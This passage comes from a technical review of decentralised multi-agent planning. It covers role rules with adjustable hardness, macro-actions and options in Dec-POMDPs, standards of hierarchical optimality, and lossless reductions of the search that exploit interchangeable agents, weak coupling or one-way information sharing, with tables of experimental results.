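Each action rule has a *hardness* h between 0 and 1. With probability h, the agent must choose one of the permitted actions, and otherwise it may choose any action. The penalty is weighted by 1 − h. At a hardness of 1, the search excludes forbidden policies and the penalty has no effect, while at a hardness of 0, all policies remain and only the incentives change.

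Soulé and colleagues tested the system in four simulated environments: predators chasing prey, cooks sharing a kitchen, robots running a warehouse and software defending a network. In each, they chose the learning algorithm that did best without an organisation, then trained new agents with the same algorithm and a hardness of 1. In three environments, they also tested a version with roles but no missions.

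| Environment | Reward with no organisation | Reward with roles only | Reward with roles and missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Kitchen | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |
| Network defence | 162.4 | – | 188.9 |

Roles and missions together raised the reward by 12 to 23 percent, made it vary less, and helped the agents' learning converge faster. Soulé and colleagues attribute the faster learning to a smaller search space. But roles alone produced only 2 percent of the reward gain in the kitchen, 18 percent in the predator task and 43 percent in the warehouse. Most of the gain came with the missions, whose bonuses guide the search without removing any policies.

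Without an organisation, 7 to 12 percent of the agents' actions broke the role rules. At a hardness of 1, none did, because the design prevents agents from choosing a forbidden action. At a hardness of 0, the rates in the kitchen and the warehouse were 7.1 and 7.8 percent, the same as with no organisation. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that penalties alone can keep agents to their roles.

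Soulé and colleagues also wrote the rules to cover every observation the agents could make, and they acknowledge that this may have biased the results. In a less predictable environment, a hard limit could block the only good action in a situation its author had not foreseen. In preliminary tests, training time grew almost in proportion to the number of rules, so a detailed organisation can offset some of the time it saves.

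## Planning over longer actions instead of single steps

A role can narrow an agent's options at each step, but the agent still has to choose at every one. A *macro-action* runs for several time steps under its own fixed controller until a stopping condition holds, so the agent chooses less often. A robot that has chosen "go to depot 1", for example, makes no further choices until it arrives. Since the number of joint policies grows doubly exponentially with the number of decisions, a team that decides less often has far fewer policies to compare.

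### What a macro-action consists of

Planners usually model macro-actions as *options*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced for single agents in 1999. An option has three parts:

- an *initiation set*, which lists the situations in which the agent may start it;
- a controller, which picks the agent's action at each step;
- a *termination condition*, which gives the probability of stopping in each situation.

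Driving to a depot is an option that a robot can start from anywhere. A controller steers the robot, and the option ends when the robot's sensors detect that it is inside the depot. A single action is also an option, one that always ends after one step.

*Modeling and Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Konidaris et al., 2019) extends options to teams. It concentrates on *local* options, whose controllers and stopping conditions depend only on the agent's own past actions and observations. For example, a robot on its way to a depot can steer around other robots without planning with them, so the team only has to coordinate the choice of destination.

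### Agents that finish at different times

A single agent chooses its next macro-action when the last one ends. In a team, one robot may reach its depot while another is still halfway to its own. If all the robots had to choose at the same time, those that finished early would stand idle. Omidshafiei, Agha-mohammadi and colleagues (2015) point out in *Decentralized Control of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes using Belief Space Macro-actions* that this leads to poor plans or plans that the robots cannot carry out.

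Each robot should ideally choose when its own macro-action ends, but the planner must then account for how far the others have got with theirs. This requires the duration, success probability and value of each macro-action from any point where a robot might be. Omidshafiei and colleagues build each task from small feedback controllers whose durations and success rates they can calculate beforehand. The duration of the whole task then follows from linear equations. If an attempt to pick up a package takes 3 minutes and succeeds with probability 0.8, and the robot retries after each failure, the expected time T satisfies T = 3 + 0.2T, which gives 3.75 minutes.

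Timing also matters in simulators that agents use for learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Event-Driven Multi-Agent Decision Processes* (Menda, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that can each fly to one of two places or stay put. They may crash if they choose the same place, but if one chooses first and the other sees its choice, both can fly safely. In a simulator with long time steps, the two choices fall within the same step, and the aircraft may learn never to move. To keep this equally rare as the team grows, the time step has to shrink with the square of the number of agents, so ten times as many agents need steps a hundred times shorter. The paper avoids this problem by using a simulator that jumps from one event to the next.

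A learning algorithm also has to match rewards to choices that last for different lengths of time. Xiao (2022), in *Macro-Action-Based Multi-Agent/Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, records what happens at every step but trains each agent only on the moments when its macro-action ended, adding up the rewards earned in between. In one test task, a robot arm finds tools and passes them to two mobile robots, which deliver them to a person. Under a centralised policy, one mobile robot waited at the arm for a second tool, because carrying two together was quicker than leaving the last one to its partner. When the robots drove a third faster, under the same policy it left without waiting, since its partner was already back. The best division of work can therefore depend on how long the macro-actions take.

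### The macro-action Dec-POMDP

Amato and colleagues call their model a MacDec-POMDP. It keeps every part of the ordinary Dec-POMDP and adds three things for each agent i:

- a set Mᵢ of macro-actions;
- a set ζᵢ of *macro-observations*, which the agent receives only when a macro-action ends;
- the probability Zᵢ(z | m, s′) of macro-observation z when macro-action m ends in state s′.

A local policy maps the agent's history of macro-actions and macro-observations to its next macro-action. A macro-observation may be as brief as "arrived at depot 1" or may record everything the agent saw on the way. Brief macro-observations keep the policy small but discard information. Choosing the best set of macro-observations remains an open problem.

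The planner calculates the value of a joint policy by unrolling it into single actions. With two agents, there are four possibilities after each step: both macro-actions end, only the first agent's ends, only the second's ends, or neither does. If the macro-actions end with probabilities β₁ and β₂, these cases have weights β₁β₂, β₁(1 − β₂), (1 − β₁)β₂ and (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂). An agent chooses a new macro-action only if its own has ended. The horizon is still measured in single steps, so it may end in the middle of a macro-action.

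### Building the policies

The exhaustive algorithm, *option-based dynamic programming* or O-DP, represents each local policy as a tree. Each node holds a macro-action, and each branch a macro-observation. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give each agent one tree for every macro-action, consisting of that macro-action alone.
2. Check whether every combination of trees is certain to last until the horizon.
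3. If not, build longer trees. Put each macro-action in turn at the root, and attach one of the existing trees to every macro-observation that can follow it, in every possible way. Then return to step 2.
4. Once all the trees are long enough, evaluate every combination from the starting state and keep the best.

The initiation sets and stopping conditions remove many trees. Amato and colleagues illustrate this with two macro-actions and four macro-observations. If any macro-observation could follow either macro-action, an agent would have 2 × 2⁴ = 32 trees of depth two. But only two macro-observations can follow the first macro-action and only three can follow the second, which leaves 4 + 8 = 12 trees. If the agent also cannot start the first macro-action after one of these observations, or the second after another, only four trees remain.

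O-DP cannot easily discard weak policy trees during planning. Ordinary dynamic programming builds policies backwards from the last step, so the number of steps each partial policy has to cover is known. In O-DP, a macro-action added at the root takes an uncertain amount of time and changes when everything below it happens. To identify weak trees, the planner would have to evaluate every partial policy for every state and every possible amount of remaining time.

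A *memory-bounded* version, O-MBDP, limits the number of trees instead. After each round of building, it simulates the earlier part of the mission with a simple heuristic policy to find a few states the team might reach. It keeps the best combination of trees for each state and discards the rest. Computation then grows only linearly with the horizon, but the algorithm may discard a tree that belongs to the best policy. It also chooses trees as if the agents knew the state, which they will not know when they act.

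### How much smaller the search can be

Two agents with three actions and two observations each have about 2.06 × 10^14 joint policies over four single steps. Suppose each agent instead chooses among three macro-actions, each lasting exactly two steps and ending with one of two macro-observations. Each agent then makes two decisions over the same four steps, and the number of joint policies falls to 3^6 = 729.

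This is an idealised case, and longer actions reduce the search only because the designer supplies few controllers or lets the agents forget some of what they observed. If the agents remember both observations they made during a macro-action, there are four macro-observations and 3^10 = 59,049 joint policies. If the designer also includes every possible two-step controller, there are 27 controllers, because each one picks one of three actions at the start and one after each of the two possible observations. The number of joint policies is then 27^10 = 3^30, the same as for single actions.

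### Three standards of optimality

A policy is *globally optimal* if no joint policy for the underlying Dec-POMDP is better. It is *hierarchically optimal* if it is the best policy that respects the given hierarchy, such as a set of macro-actions. O-DP finds the best deterministic policy that respects the hierarchy.

Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, identifies a weaker standard of optimality. A solution is *recursively optimal* if the policy for each subtask is the best one given the policies of the subtasks below it, without regard to what has to happen after the subtask ends. MAXQ learns solutions that meet this standard, for a single agent that can see the state. The designer supplies a hierarchy of subtasks and defines each by its ending conditions and a local reward, and the agent learns how to carry it out. The value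 of the whole task is a sum of values from its subtasks.

The three standards can give different results even in a small problem. Suppose robot A must bring a box out of a storeroom and hand it to robot B, which carries it to a truck. The team loses one point per minute.

| Hand-over point | Minutes for A | Minutes for B | Team's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| North door | 2 | 9 | −11 |
| South door | 4 | 5 | −9 |
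| Window | 3 | 3 | −6 |

The hierarchy contains the subtasks "bring the box to a door" and "carry the box from the door to the truck". The globally optimal plan uses the window and earns −6, but the hierarchy excludes it. The hierarchically optimal plan uses the south door and earns −9. In the recursively optimal plan, A brings the box to the nearest door as quickly as it can, and the team earns −11. The hierarchy loses 3 points, and solving A's subtask in isolation loses another 2.

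The last two standards differ here because A's subtask can end in two places. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers had missed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one end state. A designer can correct it by changing the local reward. If A loses 9 points for ending at the north door and 5 for ending at the south door, it will choose the south door. To set these penalties, the designer has to know roughly how long B will take. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes another remedy, which is to add the final destination to the information used in the subtask.

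*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* points out that an agent can more easily reuse a subtask whose solution ignores the context, since that solution depends only on local conditions. Such a subtask can also leave out more of the state. In Dietterich's experiments, MAXQ learned much faster than a method without a hierarchy when its subtasks ignored irrelevant facts. When they included those facts, MAXQ did no better than a rival hierarchical method, and sometimes did worse.

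### Why adding single actions removes the saving

A designer can guarantee that the hierarchy contains a globally optimal policy by including every single-step action among the macro-actions, along with the observations that follow them, because this makes every original policy available again. But Amato, Konidaris and Kaelbling (2014) say in *Planning with Macro-Actions in Decentralized POMDPs* that this rarely makes sense, because the planner again has to consider a choice at every step. In the four-step example, it would have at least the original 2.06 × 10^14 joint policies to search.

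In *Hierarchical Solution of Markov Decision Processes using Macro-actions*, Hauskrecht, Meuleau and colleagues (1998) measured this effect for a single agent in a maze with 121 cells and 11 rooms. One round of calculation took 0.045 seconds with single actions, 0.019 seconds with macro-actions alone and 0.12 seconds with both. Using both could still be faster overall, because a macro-action carries information across a whole room in one round. But when the planner started from overly optimistic estimates, using both took longer than using single actions alone.

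### Comparisons with single-step planners

Amato and colleagues tested their algorithms on a standard problem where two agents on a 3×3 grid must meet in one of two corners. Each agent sees its own position but never the other agent, and its moves sometimes go wrong. Each agent had two macro-actions, one for each corner. The other two methods in the table are approximate planners that use single actions. O-MBDP derives from one of them, MBDP.

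| Method | Reward, 100 steps | Time (s), 100 steps | Reward, 200 steps | Time (s), 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-MBDP | 94.4 | 133 | 194.4 | 517 |
| MBDP | 92.1 | 3,084 | 193.4 | 13,875 |
| TBDP | 92.8 | 427 | 192.1 | 1,372 |

O-MBDP was 23 to 27 times faster than MBDP and earned slightly more, so here the smaller search made up for any value loss. The other planners' times come from different computers, so they are only roughly comparable. The team can earn at most one point per step, so the macro-actions and the incomplete search together lost at most 5.6 points at either horizon.

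The exhaustive algorithm, O-DP, ran out of memory beyond horizon 10. An agent that is already in its corner stays there by choosing the same macro-action at every step. The policy trees therefore have to be nearly as deep as with single actions, which removes much of the saving.

In a harder version, four agents had to meet on a 10×10 grid, which gives 10^8 states. O-DP needed more than three hours for horizon 10, while O-MBDP solved horizon 20 in seven minutes. Its reward of 0.24 was well below the roughly 2 points the agents could earn if their moves never went wrong. This comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to unreliable moves and how much is due to the macro-actions and the search.

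The largest tests had two robots reach a goal behind movable boxes. Each could push a small box alone, but the large box required both. The macro-actions covered moving to the large box, pushing it, clearing a small box and going to the goal. These were the largest representative problems that each method solved:

| Method | Actions | States | Horizon | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O-DP | Macro-actions | 3,125,000 | 100 | 40,229 |
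| O-MBDP | Macro-actions | 50,000,000 | 100 | 4,723 |
| GMAA*-ICE (exact) | Single actions | 165,888 | 4 | 11,396 |
| TBDP (approximate) | Single actions | 2,048 | 100 | 1,078 |

The rewards are not comparable, because the robots have further to go on larger grids. The table therefore shows how much larger the problems can be, but not how much reward the macro-actions lose. In tests by Amato and colleagues, planning is slower on larger grids because the planner still evaluates policies in the original state space. They add that a larger grid should not by itself slow planning, since the robots have no more to coordinate.

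### Warehouse robots

In *Planning for Decentralized Control of Multiple Robots Under Uncertainty* (Amato, Konidaris and colleagues, 2014), the same approach controls small wheeled robots that fetch boxes from two depots. One robot can move a small box, but a large one needs two. The robots know where the depots are but not what is in them, and they can see each other only within about a metre. One planner produced the plans for three versions of the task:

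| Communication | Macro-actions for communicating | What the robots did |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Two robots went to different depots. One found the large box and waited beside it. The other delivered a small box, returned to look for more work and helped with the large one. |
| Signals within a metre | Go to a waiting room between the depots, wait there, send signal 1 or 2 | A robot that found the large box went to the waiting room. When another robot arrived, it sent signal 1, and both went to fetch the box. |
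| Coloured lights | Switch on a red or blue light in a depot, switch it off from the waiting room | A robot that found the large box switched on the red light. The next robot to reach the waiting room switched it off and came to help. |

The planner determined what the signals and colours meant, and which robot should go where, by maximising the expected reward. But people supplied the means of communicating, a place to meet, and a hand-written heuristic policy to guide the search.

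The three-robot problem has about 2.5 million states before counting what each robot observes. In later simulations, Amato and colleagues compared O-MBDP with O-DICE, which samples whole policies at random and makes the choices in the best ones more likely in the next round. At horizon 9 without communication, O-DICE earned almost as much as O-MBDP (1.158 against 1.161) and took an hour and a half instead of 45 hours. At horizon 11, O-DICE earned 3.120 without communication and 3.964 with the lights.

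### Bounds on the value loss

Experiments on large problems cannot show how much value planning with macro-actions loses, because nobody can compute the global optimum. Theorems bound this loss for single agents that see the state.

Hauskrecht and colleagues divide the states into regions, such as the rooms of a maze. A macro-action is a policy for one room and ends when the agent leaves it. To create one, they assign an estimated value to each exit and find the best policy for the room given these values. Suppose that every room has at least one macro-action based on exit values within ε of the true ones. If β is the *discount factor*, the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now, planning with these macro-actions loses at most

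2εβ / (1 − β).

If every macro-action lasts at least τ steps, the bound falls to

2εβ^τ / (1 − β^τ).

With β = 0.95 and an error of 1 point, the first formula limits the loss to 38 points. If every macro-action lasts at least ten steps, the second limits it to about 3, because the agent has fewer chances to choose badly.

The true exit values are unknown before the problem is solved. A designer can guarantee the bound by trying a range of values for every exit. If the values lie within a range of 20 points and the designer tries them 2 points apart, a room with two exits needs about 100 macro-actions and a room with four needs about 10,000. Hauskrecht and colleagues instead used one macro-action for each exit and one for staying in the room, which does not guarantee the bound. They tested these on three mazes with 25 random goals each, planning in single steps only in the room with the goal.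 The average cost of reaching the goal was 1, 14 and 8 percent higher than with single actions throughout. Planning for a new goal took about a fifth less time, but it took 22 to 24 goals to make up for the time spent preparing the macro-actions.

In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) group similar states and tie each option to one group, so that the option ends when the agent leaves that group. They give necessary and sufficient conditions for such options to preserve a nearly optimal policy in any Markov decision process with finitely many states. Under further assumptions, the guarantee extends to hierarchies with several levels.

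*Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead bounds the value of the best policy that uses a given set of options. This bound helps a planner get close to the hierarchical optimum but does not show how far that optimum lies below the global one. *Realizable Abstractions* (2025) notes that researchers disagree on what an abstraction of a decision process is, which makes such guarantees hard to compare.

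These theorems do not carry over directly to decentralised teams. If all the agents could see the whole state and started and finished their macro-actions together, a planner could treat them as one agent and apply the theorems. With separate observations, a robot cannot reliably value each exit, because that value depends on what its partners have seen and how far they have got. The situation may also change while a macro-action runs. If robot B breaks down on its way to the south door, robot A will still bring the box there, since A's controller responds only to what A can see.

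For teams, Amato and colleagues prove that O-DP finds the hierarchical optimum, but they do not bound how far this falls below the global optimum. A planner can still bound the loss for a particular problem by comparing its policy's value with an upper limit on what any team could achieve, as in the 3×3 grid. This bound is useful only if the limit is close to the best that agents with separate information can achieve.

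## Cases in which a smaller search loses nothing

Macro-actions and limits on what a role considers shrink the search but may exclude the best policy. Some team structures let a planner skip most joint policies and still find an optimal one. This is possible when agents are interchangeable, when they affect each other in only a few ways, or when each agent knows everything that the agent below it in a chain of command knows. Researchers have proved this only under conditions that a real team may not meet.

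### Counting agents instead of naming them

Suppose 12 identical agents each have two actions and two possible observations, and plan for two steps. A local policy consists of one action for the first step and one to follow each observation, so each agent has 2³ = 8 local policies and the team has 8^12 joint policies, or about 6.9 × 10^10. If the agents are interchangeable, swapping the policies of any two of them does not change the team's expected reward, so the planner only has to decide how many agents follow each of the eight policies. There are C(19, 7) = 50,388 ways to do this, by the formula that gave the 84 helicopter assignments. Karabulut and Braun prove that the best of these options has the same expected reward as the best joint policy.

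Interchangeable agents can follow different policies, so the team can still divide its work. Seven may follow one policy and five another. Making all 12 follow the same policy would leave the planner only eight options, but could lose value. For example, two identical robots that ought to search different rooms might both search the same one.

Braun and colleagues had earlier counted actions and observations instead of policies, which makes the model much smaller but the policy space much larger. Twelve agents with two actions each have 4,096 joint actions but only 13 action counts. The count "eight choose the first action and four the second", for example, replaces 495 joint actions. But a group policy must specify an action count for every possible observation count. With 13 observation counts, a two-step policy tree has 1 + 13 = 14 nodes, and each node can hold any of 13 action counts.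 That gives 13^14, or about 3.9 × 10^15 policies, over 50,000 times as many as without counting.

The number of joint policies explodes because its formula has the number of observations in the exponent, and the number of observation counts grows with the team. Karabulut and Braun avoid this by defining policies over each agent's own actions and observations. They use counts only in the model and to record how many agents follow each policy.

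| Agents | Steps | Local policies | Joint policies | Policy counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 8 | 6.9 × 10^10 | 50,388 |
| 24 | 2 | 8 | 4.7 × 10^21 | 2,629,575 |
| 12 | 3 | 128 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 6.7 × 10^16 |

For N agents with p local policies, there are at most N^p counts, which is polynomial in the size of the team. But p grows doubly exponentially with the number of steps. Doubling the size of the team in the table makes the list of counts 52 times longer, and adding a third step makes it more than a trillion times longer.

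Small teams gain little from counting, because a count can replace at most as many joint policies as there are ways to order the agents, which is two for a team of two. Over two steps of Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has 27 local policies, and counting reduces the 729 joint policies to 378. The planner also has to do extra work, such as calculating how many joint observations each count represents. Karabulut and Braun conclude that this overhead outweighs the gain unless the agents outnumber the available actions and observations by at least a factor of ten. They support the method with proofs and this worked example but report no timing tests.

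### When agents are not interchangeable

The proof requires all agents in a group to have the same actions and observations. Swapping two agents' actions or observations must also leave every transition probability, reward and observation probability unchanged in every state. Dec-Tiger meets this condition because the doors and the sounds work the same way for both agents.

The condition usually fails when the state records where each robot is, even if the robots are the same model. For example, if one robot is standing at a door and another is across the room, it matters which of them tries to open the door.

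A team whose agents are not all interchangeable may still divide into groups of interchangeable agents. With two groups of six agents and eight policies per agent, there are 1,716 ways to choose how many agents in a group follow each policy, and 2,944,656 combinations across both groups. With twelve groups of one agent, the planner must search all 6.9 × 10^10 joint policies. If a designer groups agents that are merely similar, the smaller search is no longer guaranteed to lose nothing, since the planner might give a slow robot the job that needs a fast one.

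### Planning over influences

Agents that differ from one another can still be easy to plan for if they interact little. *Towards a Unifying Characterization for Quantifying Weak Coupling in Dec-POMDPs* (Witwicki and Durfee, 2011) gives an example with three agents whose tasks take uncertain amounts of time. Agent 1 has to finish task A before agent 2 can start task D, and task C before agent 3 can start task F. Agents 2 and 3 cannot affect agent 1 or each other, and the team's reward is the sum of the three agents' individual rewards.

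Once the planner has fixed agent 1's policy, it can plan for agents 2 and 3 separately. If each agent has 1,000 policies, comparing every combination takes a billion evaluations. For each of agent 1's policies, planning separately takes 1,000 evaluations for agent 2 and 1,000 for agent 3. Comparing the totals takes another 1,000, which makes 2,001,000 in all.

The planner can save more because most details of agent 1's policy do not matter to agent 2. Agent 2 needs to know how likely agent 1 is to have finished task A by each point in time. Whether agent 1 then starts task B or does nothing has no effect on agent 2's best policy. Witwicki and Durfee call two policies *impact-equivalent* if they lead to the same best responses from every other agent, whatever the rest of the team does.

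A planner can therefore group agent 1's impact-equivalent policies into classes and compute the other agents' best responses only once per class. If the 1,000 policies form ten classes, finding these responses takes 20,000 evaluations instead of 2 million, not counting the work of sorting. From each class, the planner keeps the policy that earns the team the most when combined with those responses. It still finds the best joint policy because it skips only repeated calculations of the same responses.

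The method can lose value if a class contains policies that call for different responses. Suppose the planner treats agent 1 finishing task A at minute 3 and at minute 4 as equivalent. This is harmless if agent 2 has plenty of time. But if agent 2 can start task D only at minute 3, it should do something else when agent 1 finishes late, and the planner may miss this. When agents depend on each other strongly, there may be no impact-equivalent policies, in which case the method is still lossless but does not shrink the search.

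### Measuring how weakly agents are linked

Witwicki and Durfee use three measures of weak coupling:

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scope | The agents whose policies affect a given agent's reward | Agent 2's reward depends on agents 1 and 2 |
| State factor scope | The facts an agent needs to find its best response | Agent 2 can ignore whether task F can start |
| Degree of influence | The number of classes divided by the number of policies, for the agent with the highest ratio | 0.01 for agent 1, with 10 classes and 1,000 policies |

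In the worst case, the planning work is roughly proportional to

n × exp(X) × (d × |Π|)^ω,

plus the work of sorting the policies. Here n is the number of agents, and X is the number of possible combinations of the facts an agent needs. |Π| is the largest number of local policies any agent has and d is the degree of influence, so d × |Π| is the number of classes. The exponent ω, the *induced width*, measures how densely the agents' rewards link them. In many problems it is one less than the largest agent scope, and in the example it is 1.

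The formula implies that dense links do little harm if each agent has few distinct ways to influence the others. When ω goes from 1 to 3, the last factor rises from 2 to 8 with two classes, but from 50 to 125,000 with 50 classes.

Witwicki and Durfee tested this prediction with optimal influence-space search, an exact algorithm they had developed earlier. Each problem had four agents with three tasks each. In the *fan-out* problems, one agent's work enabled a task for each of the other three, which gives ω = 1. In the *fan-in* problems, three agents each enabled a task for the fourth, which gives ω = 3. They varied the time window for completing a task from one to five steps and used 20 random problems of each kind for every window size.

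Wider windows allow more finishing times, and the number of classes grew exponentially with the width. When the windows were narrow, the algorithm took about as long on fan-in problems as on fan-out problems, but fan-in problems became far slower to solve as the windows widened. The formula predicted this pattern but overestimated the running times, partly because only one agent in a fan-in problem has to respond to the others.

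The number of agents alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem is. Some algorithms had handled many agents when each interacted with only a few neighbours and had a state that changed independently of the others' states. But a generalised version of one of these algorithms proved impractical on problems with only two agents. Witwicki and Durfee think this was probably because each agent had to keep track of the other's state, which made the state factor scope large.

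A planner can determine the first two measures from a suitable description of the problem, but it has to estimate the degree of influence by running the sorting step on small examples. These estimates are rough because the number of classes varied widely even among problems with the same window size.

### Orders down, results up

A chain of command also limits interaction, because each unit deals mainly with the units directly above and below it. *Adaptive Decision Support for Structured Organizations* (Varakantham, Schurr and colleagues, 2011) models this with the organisational POMDP (OrgPOMDP), which represents an organisation as a tree in which every unit has its own decision problem. A parent unit's state and actions can change anything in a child's problem except what the child observes. The child's progress is part of the parent's state.

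This creates a circular dependency. The planner cannot solve the child's problem without knowing what the parent will do, and it cannot predict the results of the parent's actions without knowing how the child will respond. The algorithm resolves this from the bottom of the tree:

1. Solve the child's problem for every combination of the parent's state and action, and store the resulting policies.
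2. Simulate these policies to estimate how each of the parent's actions would change the parent's state and what the parent would observe.
3. Solve the parent's problem with these estimates, and repeat the procedure one level up.

A parent with 20 states and five actions gives each child 100 versions of its problem, although the algorithm tries to leave some out. The planner never has to combine the states and actions of all the units in one model. Varakantham and colleagues applied the method to a rescue mission and to planning for a whole air operations centre. They report that it found optimal solutions to problems too large for a conventional single-model solver, but they give no running times or rewards.

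Solving the tree from the bottom up loses nothing only if each child's reward includes the full value of its work to the rest of the organisation. Otherwise, the plan may be only recursively optimal, as when robot A brought the box to the nearest door and left robot B with the longer journey.

### When information flows in one direction

*Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) defines a chain of command by what its members know. Under *hierarchical information sharing*, every agent immediately learns, without penalty, the actions and observations of the agent directly below it. The agent at the top therefore knows everything anyone in the team knows, while the agent at the bottom knows only its own history. In a platoon of self-driving vehicles that each send their data to the vehicle behind, the leading vehicle is at the bottom of the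 hierarchy and the last vehicle is at the top.

Dec-Tiger shows why this makes planning easier. Suppose both agents have listened twice and agent 2 also receives everything agent 1 hears. Agent 1 then has four possible histories and agent 2 has 16. An ordinary planner may have to compare 3^4 × 3^16 (about 3.5 billion) combinations of decision rules to choose the agents' next actions.

Agent 2 knows agent 1's history and the plan, so it knows what agent 1 is about to do. The planner can therefore find agent 2's best action separately for each situation. A situation consists of one of agent 1's four histories, one of agent 1's three possible actions, and one of the four sequences of sounds agent 2 may itself have heard. Comparing agent 2's three actions in every situation takes 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 evaluations. For each of agent 1's histories, the planner then chooses agent 1's action with the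 highest expected value, assuming agent 2 responds with its best action.

Peralez and colleagues prove that this procedure loses no value when it chooses the agents' actions for one time step, given their plans for later steps. In a longer chain, the planner calculates values from the top agent down, then chooses actions from the bottom agent up. The work for one time step is proportional to the numbers of agents, situations and actions.

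The number of situations still grows exponentially with the size of the team and the horizon. Over T steps, the work is bounded in proportion to the following, where B is the number of sample points at which the algorithm evaluates its plans:

- with hierarchical information sharing, n × T × B² × |O|^(nT) × |A|^(1 + n(T + 1));
- without it, T × B² × |A|^((|O||A|)^(nT)).

For two agents with three actions and two observations each, planning four steps ahead, the first bound is about 3.6 × 10^8 × B². The second has about 800,000 digits. Both are worst-case bounds, and the actual work can be much smaller.

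The algorithm samples only some of the situations the planner could face, so its final plan can fall short of the optimum. Peralez and colleagues bound this shortfall and show that it shrinks as the samples become denser. Planning for one agent at a time adds no further loss.

Peralez and colleagues compared three versions of the algorithm that chose the agents' actions in different ways. One tried every combination of decision rules, another used integer programming, and the third used the new procedure. Each had 30 minutes on one processor core. The test problems included Dec-Tiger and BoxPushing for two agents, and others with larger teams. Peralez and colleagues report that the new procedure handled much larger teams without giving up optimality.

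The proof no longer applies if an agent misses even one action or observation of the agent below it, or receives one late. Suppose agent 2 does not receive the second sound agent 1 heard. Agent 2 must then take the same action whichever sound it was, even if agent 1 would act differently in the two cases. The planner can therefore no longer choose agent 2's action separately for each of agent 1's histories.

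### When agents can share information only some of the time

Radio links between agents often work only in some places or at some times. Al-Husseini and colleagues call planning under these conditions *semi-decentralised control*. Agents that are in contact pool their histories, and the others act on their own. The chance of contact can depend on the state and on the agents' actions, so a team can plan to go where it can communicate. Because the model includes teams that never communicate, planning remains NEXP-complete.

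Al-Husseini and colleagues compared the best expected rewards with no sharing, partial sharing and full sharing:

| Problem | Horizon | No sharing | Partial sharing | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 |
| Firefighting | 5 | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 |
| BoxPushing | 5 | 107.73 | 109.09 | 109.09 |
| Mars Rovers, beacons at survey sites | 6 | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 |
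| Mars Rovers, beacons at drill sites | 6 | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 |
| Medical evacuation | 7 | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 |

In the medical evacuation problem, aircraft and boats take patients from aid stations to hospitals. Partial sharing earned 96 percent as much as full sharing and almost twice as much as no sharing, but with one fewer step, all three rewards were within 1 percent of each other. In Mars Rovers, communication at the drill sites recovered almost all the value of full sharing, while communication at the survey sites recovered none, probably because the rovers most need to coordinate at the drill sites.

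Partial sharing made planning faster in some problems and slower in others. For Dec-Tiger, planning time fell to less than one second, as it did with full sharing. For Mars Rovers with beacons at the survey sites, planning time rose from 4 seconds to 143, with no gain in reward. In the evacuation problem, planning took 33 seconds with partial sharing, 2 seconds with no sharing and 1 second with full sharing.

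### The price of decentralisation

Agents may also depend on each other more or less strongly while communication stays the same. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Bhustali, Morato and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a system of four components. Each agent looks after one component and can inspect it, repair it or leave it alone. The components wear out independently, but the agents share a fixed charge for carrying out work and a penalty if the system fails.

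The *price of decentralisation* is the extra cost of a decentralised policy as a percentage of the cost of the best central plan:

(C_dec − C*) / C* × 100.

Bhustali and colleagues estimated C* with a solver that finds nearly optimal plans for a single central controller. They trained the agents with several learning algorithms and varied how many of the four components had to work for the system to run. The table compares the central plan with the cheapest policy in which each agent used only information about its own component. The last column shows the best simple maintenance schedule they found.

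| Components needed | Central plan | Best decentralised policy | Extra cost | Best simple schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 747.54 | 746.64 | None measurable | 913.03 |
| 3 | 303.93 | 309.16 | 1.7% | 358.51 |
| 2 | 138.59 | 144.31 | 4.1% | 159.32 |
| 1 | 50.41 | 53.58 | 6.3% | 70.19 |

Across seven learning algorithms, the average loss rose from 0.3 percent, when all four components were needed, to 10.3 percent, when one was enough. The trend was the same in smaller systems and with a lower penalty for failure.

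If the system needs every component, each agent should keep its own component working whatever the others do. If one component is enough, the value of a repair depends on the condition of the other components, which the agent cannot see. In this case, the central plan maintained the two components that were cheapest to repair and let the other two fail. The best decentralised policy made the same choice, but its two active agents never inspected their components, and each made a repair every five steps, at different times. The agents had in effect learned fixed roles, which worked fairly well but left them unable to respond to the actual damage.

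Part of the loss comes from learning algorithms that represent the team's value as a sum of separate values for each agent. Suppose two agents each look after one component, and both components have failed. The first agent's repair costs 10, the second's costs 20, and a system failure costs 100. If the system needs only one working component, only the first agent should make a repair. But averaged over the second agent's two options, the team's cost is 20 if the first agent makes its repair and 60 if it does not. For the second agent, the figures are 25 and 55. Both agents therefore make repairs, and the team pays 30 instead of 10. If the system needs both components, the same averaging correctly leads both agents to make repairs.

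The extra cost remained even when agents had more information. In one algorithm, every agent had information about all four components but still chose its actions separately. When one component was needed, the algorithm's best policy cost 6.8 percent more than the central plan, which was slightly worse than the best policy based on local information.

The average extra cost of 10.3 percent therefore overstates what the team loses by dividing information and control. The best possible decentralised policy costs no more than the best one Bhustali and colleagues found, so this loss is at most about 6.3 percent if their estimate for the central plan is accurate. The solver could not produce a central plan for more than four components, so the extra cost in larger systems is unknown.

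## Learning roles and subtasks from experience

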